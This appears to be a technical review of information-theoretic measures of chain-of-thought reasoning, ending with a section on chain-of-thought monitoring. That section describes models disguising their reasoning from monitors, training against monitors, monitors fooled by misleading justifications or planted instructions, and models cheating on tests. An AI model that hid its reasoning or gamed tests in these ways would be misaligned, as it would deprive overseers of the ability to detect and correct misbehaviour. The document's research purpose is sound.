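A single pair of states is too small a sample for HSIC, so the code must take its sample from somewhere else. Qian and colleagues draw a separate curve for each problem, so the 100 problems probably do not form the sample. The best clue is that Yauw and colleagues report following Qian and colleagues' implementation and using only the first 512 coordinates of each hidden state.

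The code may treat these 512 coordinates as 512 samples, each pairing a coordinate of the token's state with the same coordinate of the solution's state, though neither paper confirms this. If so, the score measures whether coordinates with similar values in one vector also have similar values in the other. A token state of (1, 1, 5, 5) would then score high with a solution state of (2, 2, 9, 9) and low with (2, 9, 2, 9).

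Such a score would measure how closely two vectors resemble each other, like a correlation coefficient that can also detect curved relationships. It would not estimate mutual information (MI), which describes a whole distribution. The score could be high because of anything the two vectors share, including patterns that appear in all of the model's hidden states.

Most of the reported averages are above the formula's maximum of 1, which adds to the uncertainty. They may come from a normalised form of HSIC that sums squared correlations between functions of the two variables and can exceed 1, but the papers give only the ordinary formula.

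### Peaks without information about the answer

After removing punctuation and other tokens with little meaning, Qian and colleagues kept 15 words for their method of extending the reasoning: "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". Except for "I", which is always capitalized, these capitalized forms normally open a sentence. In the medical questions, the additional peak tokens were "Admin", "Perform", "She" and "He", which could also open a sentence or an answer option.

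This suggests that sentence boundaries could also explain the peaks. Two last-layer states that are close together give similar next-token predictions. If the solution's state comes from its last token, it belongs to the end of a sentence, where the model predicts a new sentence or a line break. That state would then resemble every other end-of-sentence state, whatever the solution's content. The peaks would fall on sentence openings, many of which are words like "So" and "Wait".

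Some details fit this explanation less well. The common peak tokens for QwQ-32B include "the" and "we", which usually occur inside sentences. Qian and colleagues do not specify which solution token they take the state from, and Yauw and colleagues average over all the answer's tokens, which would weaken the effect.

A researcher could test whether the peaks depend on the answer by pairing the model's reasoning on one problem with the solution to another and recomputing the scores. If the peaks stay on the same tokens, they do not depend on the answer. With 100 problems, each trace can be compared with 99 wrong solutions. A token's score would be convincing if it were higher with the right solution than with at least 95 of the wrong ones.

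The wrong solutions should come from similar problems, because the "answer" includes a full worked solution and reasoning about triangles may resemble any solution about triangles. The control takes one pass of the model over each solution and a recalculation of the scores, with no new reasoning to generate. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yauw and colleagues report this control.

### What the error bounds prove

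Qian and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that higher MI goes with fewer errors. Let y be the correct answer, h₁ to h_T the hidden states, and I the MI between y and all the states together. If there are m possible answers and p is the probability of error, their two theorems are

p ≥ [H(y) − I − H_b(p)] / ln(m − 1)

p ≤ ½ [H(y) − I]

where H_b(p) is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome with error probability p. The first is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result. The second requires entropy in bits.

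The bounds use the exact total MI, which already equals H(y) by the end of the question, before any reasoning. The first theorem therefore gives only a zero or negative lower bound on p, and the second implies that the model never makes a mistake.

The argument fails because the proof defines p as the error of an ideal reader who sees all the hidden states and picks the most probable answer. The model itself may do much worse. Suppose the answers A, B, C and D are equally likely, and a model always gives the next letter in the cycle, answering B when the correct answer is A. Its output determines the correct answer, so I = H(y) and the upper bound is zero, but the model is wrong every time.

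The theorems also don't cover HSIC. Qian and colleagues write the total MI as a sum of conditional terms, each of which counts only the information a state adds to the earlier ones. The HSIC scores in a trace are not conditional, so ten peaks that reflect the same fact would count it ten times. The scores also can't replace MI in comparisons between models. Llama-70B's mean score is about 1/55 of Qwen-7B's, but that isn't evidence that the larger model has less information about the answers.

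In the published version, Qian and colleagues add that the total MI has an upper limit and that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. They claim only that peaks "may" raise the total for traces of a fixed length. But at any length, the total depends on all the states together, and a peak in a separate kernel score does not show that the total has risen.

### What suppressing the words shows

The suppression test is an experiment, so it can provide evidence about causes. It shows that models reason worse when they cannot use certain words. The test does not directly change the hidden states, and it uses the score only to choose the words, so the same list taken from a dictionary of connectives would have given the same result.

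The comparison may also have been uneven. Qian and colleagues do not say whether they chose random tokens that were as common as the thinking tokens. A language model's vocabulary contains over 100,000 tokens, most of which hardly ever appear in a solution, so banning a few at random would have little effect. A fairer control would ban words that are as common as "So" and "Let" but do not appear at peaks.

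Other experiments cast doubt on the importance of the reflective words in particular. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* lowered the probability of "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay", and accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed at any of the five difficulty levels. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked such words completely, using a list of the 15 most frequent keywords from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition. Reasoning became more efficient, and performance stayed acceptable.

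These results may be compatible with those of Qian and colleagues, because the word lists differ. The peak tokens also include "So", "Let", "Since" and "Therefore", which almost any mathematical argument needs. Losing those words may cause most of the damage, while losing "Wait" and "Hmm" may mainly shorten the text. Banning words completely may also have a different effect from lowering their probability. Testing the two groups of words separately in the same model would show whether the word lists explain the difference in results.

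The practical methods have a similar limitation. Representation recycling cannot use the score on a new problem, because the score requires the correct answer. Instead, it recycles the states at words from the earlier list, whether or not those states would have been peaks. Qian and colleagues do not report recycling states at other common words. AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so if a model originally solved half of them, a relative gain of 20% would be three more problems.

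Appending a thinking token after a model has finished gives it another chance to find its mistakes. The improvement may come from the extra reasoning, which a different word might have prompted just as well.

### Token entropy as a rival

Token entropy may be an easier way to find important words. It is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, so computing it requires neither a correct answer nor a kernel. If a model considers eight words equally likely, the entropy is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. It is close to zero in the middle of a familiar phrase, where only one continuation is plausible. Sentence openings often allow many continuations, so tokens with high entropy may overlap with the mutual-information peaks.

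*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tested token entropy as a way to select tokens for training. The experiment trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to whether its answers are right. One version learned from all tokens, and another only from the 20% with the highest entropy. The second version performed at least as well as the first, and sometimes better, across six benchmarks.

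This is stronger evidence that a selection method works than the suppression test, because the method selected individual positions in a text rather than a list of words. It does not show that high-entropy tokens carry information about the correct answer, because entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and that uncertainty may be only about phrasing.

A researcher could compare the two methods directly by selecting the same number of positions by kernel score and by entropy, replacing the token at each position with a plausible alternative, and recording how often the final answer changes. If the kernel score added nothing beyond entropy, there would be little reason to compute it. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yauw and colleagues make this comparison.

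### The 2026 follow-up

Yauw and colleagues applied the score to three of the same reasoning models in four domains, with 200 problems in each. They used GSM8K for mathematics, short Python tasks for code, true-or-false expressions for logic and multiple-choice questions for common sense. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
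|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

The two Qwen models have opposite patterns at the same bandwidth. The bandwidth sweep already cast doubt on Qwen-7B's smaller hidden states as the explanation. Yauw and colleagues also used only 512 coordinates in the formula for every model, so the scale of the values in those coordinates is a more likely cause.

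The form of the answer also varies between domains. It is a number of one or two tokens in mathematics, a reference program in code, and an explanation of 52 to 74 tokens in common sense. For logic, the plain answers "True" and "False" made the kernel similarities collapse, so Yauw and colleagues replaced them with a sentence that contains the whole expression and its value. Because this sentence repeats the question, a high score may reflect a match with the question. In every domain, the detection rate depends partly on the answer's wording.

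To test stability, Yauw and colleagues had each model solve the 200 mathematics problems three times with random sampling. For each problem, they divided the number of peaks common to all three traces by the number of distinct peaks found in at least one. Among problems with peaks, this ratio averaged 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B.

The share of each trace's peaks that recur is higher than these overlap figures. An overlap of 0.25 means that half of each trace's peaks recur in all three traces, assuming that each trace has the same number of peaks and that every peak is in either all three traces or only one. For Llama-8B, the corresponding share is 23%. But the most frequent recurring peak in each model was the token that opens nearly every trace: "First" for Qwen-7B, "Okay" for Qwen-14B and a line break for Llama-8B. That token is the same for almost every problem,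 so it is unlikely to carry information about a particular answer.

It is also unclear whether the overlap counts shared positions or shared tokens. The formula defines the peaks as positions in the trace, while the text describes them as recurring tokens. If the overlap compares positions, it would be low even for a perfectly accurate score, because the three traces soon diverge.

Yauw and colleagues also found no significant difference in stability, for any model, between problems the model solved all three times and those it missed at least once. For Qwen-14B, the comparison had little statistical power because only five of the problems it missed at least once had peaks.

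### Are peaks deeper than other tokens?

Yauw and colleagues also tested whether peaks are tokens that need more computation. They converted the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities and called a token deep if these probabilities settled near their final values only in roughly the last 15% of layers. On average, 82% of peaks were deep, ranging from 63% to 94% across models and domains. They consider this decisive evidence that peaks are a subset of deep tokens.

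However, between 46% and 76% of all tokens were deep, so peaks chosen at random would often be deep too. The 63% for Llama-8B on code may not be above chance, while the 94% for Qwen-14B on logic is well above it. The result supports a moderate association between peaks and deep tokens in most cases. Deep tokens are so common that being deep is weak evidence that a token is important. The comparison also does not involve the correct answer, so it cannot show that peaks carry information about that answer.

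### Do solved problems have fewer peaks?

The follow-up claims that problems a model truly solves have fewer and weaker peaks than problems it solves by luck. Yauw and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into three groups. "Genuine" problems were answered correctly in all three samples and had at least one recurring peak. "Lucky" problems were answered correctly at least once but had no recurring peak, and "Silent" problems were never answered correctly.

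The published counts do not fit these definitions. Qwen-14B solved 188 of the 200 problems (94%) in all three samples. Its 68 Genuine and 120 Lucky problems also total 188, so it solved every Lucky problem every time. The counts for the other two models add up in the same way.

| Number of problems | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three samples | 159 | 188 | 116 |
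| – "Genuine" | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| – "Lucky", with peaks | 43 | 21 | 47 |
| – "Lucky", without peaks | 58 | 99 | 1 |
| Remaining problems ("Silent") | 41 | 12 | 84 |

The definitions could still be right if no model ever solved a problem in only one or two of its three samples, but that is very unlikely. The appendix also describes Llama-8B's Silent group as including problems with a wrong answer in at least one run. The groups therefore seem to separate problems a model always solved from those it missed at least once, then divide the always-solved problems by whether their peaks recur, which gives no reason to think the Lucky group's answers were correct by luck.

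The direction of the result also appears to be reversed. Yauw and colleagues compare the groups using a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1, which is −0.93 for the number of peaks in Qwen-14B. In the main text, they interpret the negative sign to mean that Genuine problems have fewer peaks. But 99 of the 120 Lucky problems have no peaks in any sample, while every Genuine problem has at least one. The appendix gives the correlation between Genuine problems and these 99 as −1 "by construction", so a negative value must mean that Genuine problems have more peaks.

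The other published figures confirm this. The appendix gives an average of −0.575 for the 21 Lucky problems with peaks. Counting the other 99 as −1, the average for the whole Lucky group is (99 × −1 + 21 × −0.575) / 120 = −0.926, which matches the reported value. The same calculation reproduces the results for Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. It also shows that the peak counts come from the three sampled traces, not the separate trace that Yauw and colleagues used for the detection rates.

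After this correction, the finding is that problems with recurring peaks have more peaks. That would be likely even if the score were unrelated to reasoning, because traces with more peaks have more chances to share one.

The same counts allow a more useful comparison, which Yauw and colleagues do not make, between the problems a model always solved and those it missed at least once. For Qwen-7B, 64% of the always-solved problems had a peak in at least one sample, compared with 66% of the others. The figures are 47% and 42% for Qwen-14B, although the 42% comes from only 12 problems, and 99% and 96% for Llama-8B. In these data, the presence of a peak is almost unrelated to whether a model reliably solves a problem.

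## Are scores computed from output probabilities more reliable?

Scores computed from output probabilities are more reliable for one quantity, the mutual information (MI) between a model's chain of thought and its own output. Most of that calculation uses exact probabilities from the model, and sampling can give lower and upper estimates for the rest. Scores that measure progress towards the correct answer are less reliable because they depend heavily on which model processes the chain.

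### What the model's probabilities settle

An estimator for hidden states has to learn from samples how two variables are related. With output probabilities, this step is unnecessary. If a researcher gives the model a question x, a chain of thought z and an output o, a single pass gives p(o|z,x), the exact probability that the model would write o after z. For a given question, the MI between chain and output is the average of

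ln p(o|z,x) − ln p(o|x)

The first term is exact. The second contains the output's average probability over every chain the model could have written, and there are too many chains to list. The sampling error comes from estimating this average from a few chains and from averaging the result over a limited number of outputs.

The MI also depends on the sampling temperature. Temperatures above 1 flatten the model's probabilities and those below 1 sharpen them. At the temperature of 1.2 that Anwar and colleagues used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.86 and 0.14. If the model that opens with "Since" or "But" chose its answers at this temperature, the MI would fall from 0.368 to 0.292 nats. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the same chain and output, so the MI is zero.

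The advantage shrinks when the target is the correct answer, because the model's probability for that answer is only a prediction, which may be poor.

### Information gain per step

Ton and colleagues train their supervisor model to make this forecast. They cut each chain after every step, add a separator token and the correct final answer, and train the supervisor to predict the text after the separator. A chain with three steps gives four training examples, one of which has only the question before the separator. The information gain of a step is how much the step raises the supervisor's log-probability for the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The supervisor is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for the arithmetic test and the much smaller GPT-2 for two of the others.

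"Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory" compares information gain with two methods that also need only final answers. An outcome classifier reads a partial chain and predicts whether the model will get the right answer. Math-Shepherd has a model finish the chain several times from each step and counts the correct results. With either method, a sudden drop in the score after a step suggests that the step is wrong.

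The tests were as follows:

- **Simulation.** A program applied five operations to a list of five numbers. In the hardest version, step 3 failed whenever one of the numbers from step 2 exceeded 150. The classifier could foresee the failure after step 2, so it blamed the wrong step. Math-Shepherd could not locate the error because every completion failed, wherever it started.
- **Arithmetic.** In the 3x + 2y test, most of Llama-3-8B's errors came when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict them from the question. Its average forecast was 0.24 after every step.
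- **Altered GSM8K.** GPT-4 rewrote solutions to school-level word problems so that the multiplications were wrong. Ton and colleagues then kept only wrong chains with both multiplication and subtraction, and correct chains with neither. The classifier blamed subtraction as well as multiplication.
- **PRM800K.** Human annotators had graded each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems.

The table shows how well each method identified individual wrong steps. It omits the classifier's arithmetic result, which is unclear, and Math-Shepherd where Ton and colleagues did not run it.

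| Test | Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Information gain | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| | Outcome classifier | 77% | 98% | 54% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | Information gain | 76% | 51% | 2% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 53% | 99% | 86% |
| Altered GSM8K | Information gain | 72% | 95% | 62% |
| | Outcome classifier | 58% | 100% | 100% |
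| PRM800K | Information gain | 74% | 84% | 37% |
| | Outcome classifier | 69% | 55% | 18% |

Information gain has the highest accuracy in every test, but Ton and colleagues designed the simulation and the altered GSM8K data to expose a weakness in the other methods. On PRM800K, the fairest comparison, information gain leads by five percentage points. Even on the altered GSM8K data, it wrongly flagged 62% of the correct steps.

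### What the method assumes about steps

The theory behind information gain treats every problem as a sequence of basic operations, such as addition and multiplication. It assumes that a model can only combine operations it has learned. It also assumes that, given the earlier steps, the result of a wrong operation carries no information about the result of the right one. From these assumptions, Ton and colleagues prove that once a model reaches a necessary operation it has not learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer.

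One of the paper's examples shows how the assumption can fail. For x = 51,290, Llama-3-8B wrote that 3x is 153,770, when the correct value is 153,870. It then added 2y correctly and got 335,206 instead of 335,306. Because the first step is wrong by only one digit, it still gives the supervisor most of the information it needs, so a wrong step can have a high gain.

The altered GSM8K data also conflict with the theory. Every chain with a subtraction contains a wrong multiplication, and in two of the three examples that Ton and colleagues print, the subtraction uses the wrong product. The theory predicts no gain from a subtraction that does this. Yet subtraction had the highest average gain of the four operations (1.06, compared with 0.026 for multiplication). The supervisor may be learning from the wording of the step, which describes what to calculate even when the numbers are wrong.

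Someone also has to decide where each step begins and ends. Averaging the gain by type of operation, as in the GSM8K test, requires labelling the steps too, which Ton and colleagues did with GPT-4. They suggest that common-sense reasoning could be divided into causal, temporal and spatial steps, but leave testing this to future work.

*CASE* (2026) shows that a predictor that reads the chain gives a lower bound on the MI between chain and answer. But information gain is the difference between two such bounds, so it may be above or below the true conditional MI. For example, if the supervisor handles very short chains badly, the next step will look more informative than it is.

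Averaging over the answer's tokens also changes the scale. In the arithmetic test, the supervisor had to predict text such as "3x + 2y = 335306.0", which begins with the same tokens in every example. These tokens are easy to predict after any chain, so they lower the average gain without carrying any information. A gain of 0.67 in arithmetic therefore can't be compared directly with a gain of 1.06 in word problems.

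### Step-wise gain without a supervisor

Researchers can avoid the expense of training a supervisor by using the model's own probabilities. *Think or Not?* (2025) prompts for a final answer after each step and calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities for the candidate answers. The gain is the fall in entropy from one step to the next, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. The paper also defines a version that uses the correct answer, but the printed formula has its sign reversed, so the score is negative when a step makes that answer more likely.

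Reading a single token works well for multiple-choice questions but badly for long answers, which may differ only in later tokens. For example, the correct sum 335,306 and Llama's answer of 335,206 start with the same three digits, so the first token may not distinguish them.

In the tests, entropy generally fell during chains that led to correct answers. But those chains already had lower entropy before the first step than chains that led to wrong answers, so part of the difference comes from the question rather than the reasoning. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, entropy first rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that the early steps reduced overconfidence. If so, a step can be useful even when its measured gain is negative.

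The same paper uses entropy to decide when to stop reasoning. With QwQ-32B on six benchmarks, stopping once the entropy fell below a threshold cut token use by 50.8%, while average accuracy rose by 1.1%. This is good evidence that a system can use answer entropy to judge when further reasoning is unlikely to help. This use doesn't require entropy to accurately measure information about the truth.

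The paper's other score, InfoBias, is the negative of the MI between the model's reasoning and a reference solution. It is estimated from sampled texts, so it lacks the advantage of exact probabilities. The paper's error bound for this estimate shrinks as the number of samples grows, but one term has an unstated constant. For the usual frequency-counting estimator, that constant depends on the number of possible values, which is enormous for reasoning text.

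*InfoDensity* (2026) averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each reasoning step, and treats a fall in this average from step to step as a sign of quality. That entropy includes uncertainty about wording, so a step that copies out a formula may score well just because the next symbol is easy to predict.

Entropy-based gains track correctness only if, among the steps that reduce the entropy of the answer, the log-probability of the right answer rises on average. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state this condition formally, and in a controlled experiment they found that the link between entropy-based gains and correctness emerged during supervised fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore check the condition for each model before using entropy in place of correctness.

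### Comparing a chain with its alternatives

Anwar and colleagues instead score the link between a chain and the model's own output, using K responses to the same question to estimate the unknown average p(o|x). For response i, the score is

ln p(o_i|z_i,x) − ln [ (1/K) Σ_k p(o_i|z_k,x) ]

An appendix shows that this is the InfoNCE formula with the model's own log-probability as the critic. It therefore has the same ceiling of ln K, which is 2.77 nats for 16 chains.

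On average, the score equals the information that an output gives about which of the K numbered chains produced it. With 16 chains, this information is at most ln 16, the maximum entropy of a number from 1 to 16. It also cannot exceed the MI between chain and output, because the output depends on the number only through the chain it refers to. The expected score is therefore a lower bound on the MI.

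Leaving the output's own chain out of the average gives an upper bound instead:

ln p(o_i|z_i,x) − ln [ (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k≠i} p(o_i|z_k,x) ]

The model generated the other chains independently of this output, so the average probability of o_i under those chains is an unbiased estimate of p(o_i|x). By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so subtracting it makes the score too high on average. Poole and colleagues described this upper bound in 2019. It requires no more model passes, because both scores use the same table of probabilities for K outputs under K chains.

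We can test these scores on the model that opens with "Since" or "But", because its exact MI is known to be 0.368 nats. Suppose K = 4, one chain opens with "Since", and the other three open with "But". After the "Since" chain, the model answers "yes", which has probability 0.9 under that chain and 0.1 under each of the others.

1. The average over all four chains is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3, so the lower score is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10.
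2. The average over the other three chains is 0.1, so the upper score is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.
3. The true average is 0.5, so the exact pointwise score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

Both scores are too high here, because the group happens to contain only one "Since". The bounds hold on average, not for each response. Averaging over every possible group and output gives:

| Chains per group | Lower score | Exact MI | Upper score |
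|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.368 | 0.523 |
| 16 | 0.348 | 0.368 | 0.391 |

With 16 chains, the interval is only 0.043 nats wide. A researcher still needs enough questions or repeated groups to average out the scatter, but need not assume that the data are normally distributed or have a simple structure.

### When the interval becomes too wide

The example is easy because every chain gives each answer a substantial probability, but longer outputs are harder. Suppose one chain in 1,000 gives a particular program a probability of 0.5, while the rest give it almost none. The program's average probability is then about 0.0005, and its exact score after one of those rare chains is ln(0.5/0.0005) = 6.91 nats.

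The rare chains dominate the true average, but in 98.5% of groups of 16, none of the other 15 chains will be of the rare kind. The lower score is then stuck at 2.77. If the other chains each give the program a probability of e^−40, the upper score is 39.3.

Sampling more chains raises the ceiling only slowly. To raise it to 7 nats, a researcher would need about 1,100 chains per question and about 1.2 million calculations to score every output under every chain. Anwar and colleagues describe their lower score as having high bias but low variance, so a stable value near the ceiling is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

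They also divide the score by the number of tokens in the output, so that training does not reward unnecessary length. The ceiling is then 0.055 nats per token for a 50-token output and 0.014 for a 200-token output. In one experiment, a model trained to increase the score translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and averaged 0.059 nats per token. If the estimator worked as described, the outputs must typically have had fewer than about 47 tokens. If they were close to that length, most of the scores would be near the ceiling, where the estimator can no longer measure an increase.

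Dividing scores by output length can also reverse a ranking. A 10-token output with a score of 1 nat gets 0.1 nats per token, while a 100-token output with a score of 2 nats gets 0.02. Comparing the total information in each requires the undivided scores.

### Whose probabilities?

All these scores depend on which model reads the chain. For example, a monitor that cannot predict the answer from "Since" or "But" might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 after either word. Every score computed from the monitor's probabilities would then be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the original model's probabilities give an average of 0.368 nats for the same text and answers.

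Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve equations without letting a monitor follow its reasoning. The run with the most heavily disguised reasoning had by far the highest mutual-information score, because they computed the score from the model's own probabilities. They suggest using the monitor's probabilities instead to avoid rewarding such disguises, but expect this to make estimation and training harder.

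With any reader, the lower score is, on average, a lower bound on the MI between the chain and the original model's output, but the upper score is an upper bound only when computed from the original model's probabilities. A low score from a monitor may mean that the chain contains little information about the output or that the monitor cannot extract it. Computing both scores from the original model's probabilities can help distinguish these cases.

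Information gain depends even more on the supervisor that reads the steps. The exact gain of every step in the arithmetic test is zero, so the reported gains reflect the supervisor's limits. A much weaker supervisor might not benefit from any of the steps.

### What the scores can be trusted for

The value of the MI can be trusted when outputs are short and the interval between the lower and upper scores is narrow, provided that the outputs are scored with the same probabilities used to sample them. Anwar and colleagues' results on a set of hard mathematics problems cast doubt on whether they met this requirement, because the lower score averaged −0.116 and −0.160 nats per token in two of their training set-ups, each with three runs.

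The exact estimator cannot have a negative average. For any fixed group of chains, those that make an output more likely than the group average also produce it more often, and dividing by length does not change this. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 and scoring at 1 could produce negative averages, because unlikely outputs would appear more often than their scored probabilities imply. Another possible cause is small differences between the program that generated the text and the one that calculated the probabilities. Until someone finds the cause, the published values are not reliable measurements in nats.

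Score comparisons are most reliable within one model and one task, for outputs of similar length and scores well below the ceiling. On a coding task, scores for a DeepSeek model were almost 100 times smaller than for the other models that Anwar and colleagues tested. Its reasoning was not necessarily almost 100 times less informative, because the models may have written outputs of different lengths and varied them to different degrees. Information gain can also misrank steps. On PRM800K, it averaged 0.058 for steps that annotators marked as wrong and −0.011 for neutral steps.

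The evidence for information gain and answer entropy is strongest when they are used for prediction. Information gain identified wrong steps better than the outcome classifier did on PRM800K, and using answer entropy halved the length of QwQ-32B's reasoning without lowering its average accuracy. Researchers could check both results without knowing the true MI.

Output probabilities provide better evidence about causes than a table of openings and answers. A researcher calculates p(o|z_k,x) by replacing one chain with another and recording how the model's output probabilities change, which is an experiment on the model. In ordinary sampling from a fixed question, the sampled text is also the only thing that differs between runs before the output begins, so an answer that varies between runs cannot have been fixed before the first word. A reliably positive MI, with the original model as the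 reader, therefore shows that the text of the chain affects the output.

A high score computed from output probabilities does not show which part of the text matters, since a reasoning chain that states its answer in the first sentence and then justifies it will also score highly.

A score of zero is even easier to misread, because a model can score zero on a problem it cannot solve without writing out its working. Suppose it always works the problem out correctly and answers 42. Every chain then gives 42 a probability of 1, so both scores are ln(1/1) = 0.

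## What can such scores tell a monitor that reads the chain of thought?

High mutual information (MI) between a model's chain of thought and its output means that the chain could help a reader predict what the model will do, but a given monitor may not be able to understand the chain, and the chain may not reveal the misconduct the monitor is looking for. A chain can still be useful when the estimate is low, because it can expose every case of a rare misbehaviour while sharing less than 0.01 nats with the output. MI has worked better as a training reward than as a measurement, and training on the score makes it a worse measurement.

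### Why monitors read the chain, and why this may stop working

When a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor flags a response, developers can block it, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Some tasks need more consecutive steps than a model can carry out in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results. On easier tasks, models tend to reason in writing even though they don't have to. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) calls CoT monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

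Korbak and colleagues also list ways monitoring could fail. Heavier reinforcement learning may make the text drift from ordinary language. Developers may train the chain directly, for instance to shorten it, or change it unintentionally by training the final output. New architectures may let models reason without writing anything. The best-known danger is training a model against the monitor itself. This can severely degrade the monitor's performance, according to Anwar and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues.

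Some of this decline may already have begun. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models did.

### How much a monitor can gain from the chain

Anwar and colleagues work out what MI implies for a monitor. In their set-up, a model receives a prompt X, writes a chain Z and then produces an output O. The monitor wants to know an attribute Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One reads only the prompt, and the other reads the prompt and the chain. If δ is the second monitor's advantage in accuracy, then

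0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The proof has three steps:

1. Each ideal monitor picks the most probable value of Y, so its chance of being right is the highest probability in its distribution. Reading the chain cannot raise that maximum by more than the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this sum to √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution is from another.
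3. The average of D over prompts and chains is I(Y;Z|X), and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

Step 1 gives a looser limit than necessary. Probabilities add up to 1, so if one rises, the others fall by the same total. The largest rise is therefore at most half the sum of the absolute changes, which halves the limit to √(I/2).

The table applies both limits to a yes-or-no attribute for which both answers are equally likely given the prompt. The second column gives the minimum information an ideal monitor needs to reach each accuracy. Anwar and colleagues derive this minimum from Fano's inequality.

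| Accuracy with the chain | Information needed, in nats | Actual gain, in points | Published limit | Halved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 20 | 41 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 40 | 86 | 43 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 49 | over 100 | 56 |

The 90% row is the earlier example of the model that opens with "Since" or "But". A small amount of information can allow a large gain. At 0.02 nats, the published limit permits a gain of 20 points. The halved limit permits 10, which an ideal monitor can achieve. To rule out a gain of one point, a researcher would have to show that the MI is below 0.00005 nats with the published limit, or 0.0002 with the halved one. Above 0.5 nats, the published limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules out any gain.

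The MI in the formula is between the chain and the attribute, whereas the score that Anwar and colleagues compute is between the chain and the whole output. The chain rule connects the two:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the chain can help a monitor detect an attribute of the output only if it shares information with that output. But all of that information may be in the last term. Suppose a chain reveals whether a program will use a loop or recursion, each equally likely, and cheating is equally common in both. The chain and the output then share at least 0.693 nats, but the chain may not help detect cheating. This is why Anwar and colleagues call a positive MI necessary but not sufficient.

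### What a low estimate leaves open

Suppose a model cheats in one answer out of 1,000 and always says so in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain can catch every case. Yet I(Y;Z|X) is only 0.0079 nats, and reading the chain raises accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, because a monitor that never flags anything is already right 99.9% of the time. If a researcher samples 16 chains for each of 50 questions, there is a 45% chance that none of the 800 chains involves cheating. In that case, the estimate is exactly zero if the honest outputs do not otherwise vary.

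A lower bound cannot show how large the MI could be. The leave-one-out upper estimate from the previous section could in principle, if the sample is large enough to include the rare cases. The published lower estimates are also too imprecise for this purpose. The impossible average of −0.160 nats per token from the previous section is off by hundreds of times the 0.0002 nats that matter here.

Dividing by output length makes low scores look less important than they are. A score of 0.004 nats per token for a 50-token program is 0.2 nats in total, which allows a gain of up to 63 points under the published limit and 32 under the halved one.

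A low score can also occur when the chain would help a real monitor. The ideal monitor that reads only the prompt already knows how often the model cheats. If the model cheats every time, this monitor learns nothing new from the chain, so the MI with the attribute is zero. A real monitor meeting the model for the first time doesn't know this and could learn a great deal from a chain in which the model openly plans to cheat. In one of the experiments below, a model cheated on about 96% of problems and its MI estimate was only 0.002 nats per token, but a real monitor still judged 92% of its responses correctly.

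### Why real monitors fall short

Anwar and colleagues split the shortfall of a real monitor into two parts. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the chain. The *elicitation error* measures how badly it would judge the attribute even if it knew the output. Both are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, and the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

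√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

In the "Since" or "But" example, a monitor that still assigns equal probability to both answers after reading the opening has an information gap of 0.368 nats, which is the entire MI. Its accuracy is 50% instead of the 90% that the opening makes possible.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. They cite monitors that accepted misleading justifications or followed instructions planted in the text they read. A stronger monitor or more time to think may reduce such errors. The information gap matters more if the model writes in a way that outsiders cannot interpret. Using the model as its own monitor removes the gap by definition, but this helps only if the model judges its own work honestly.

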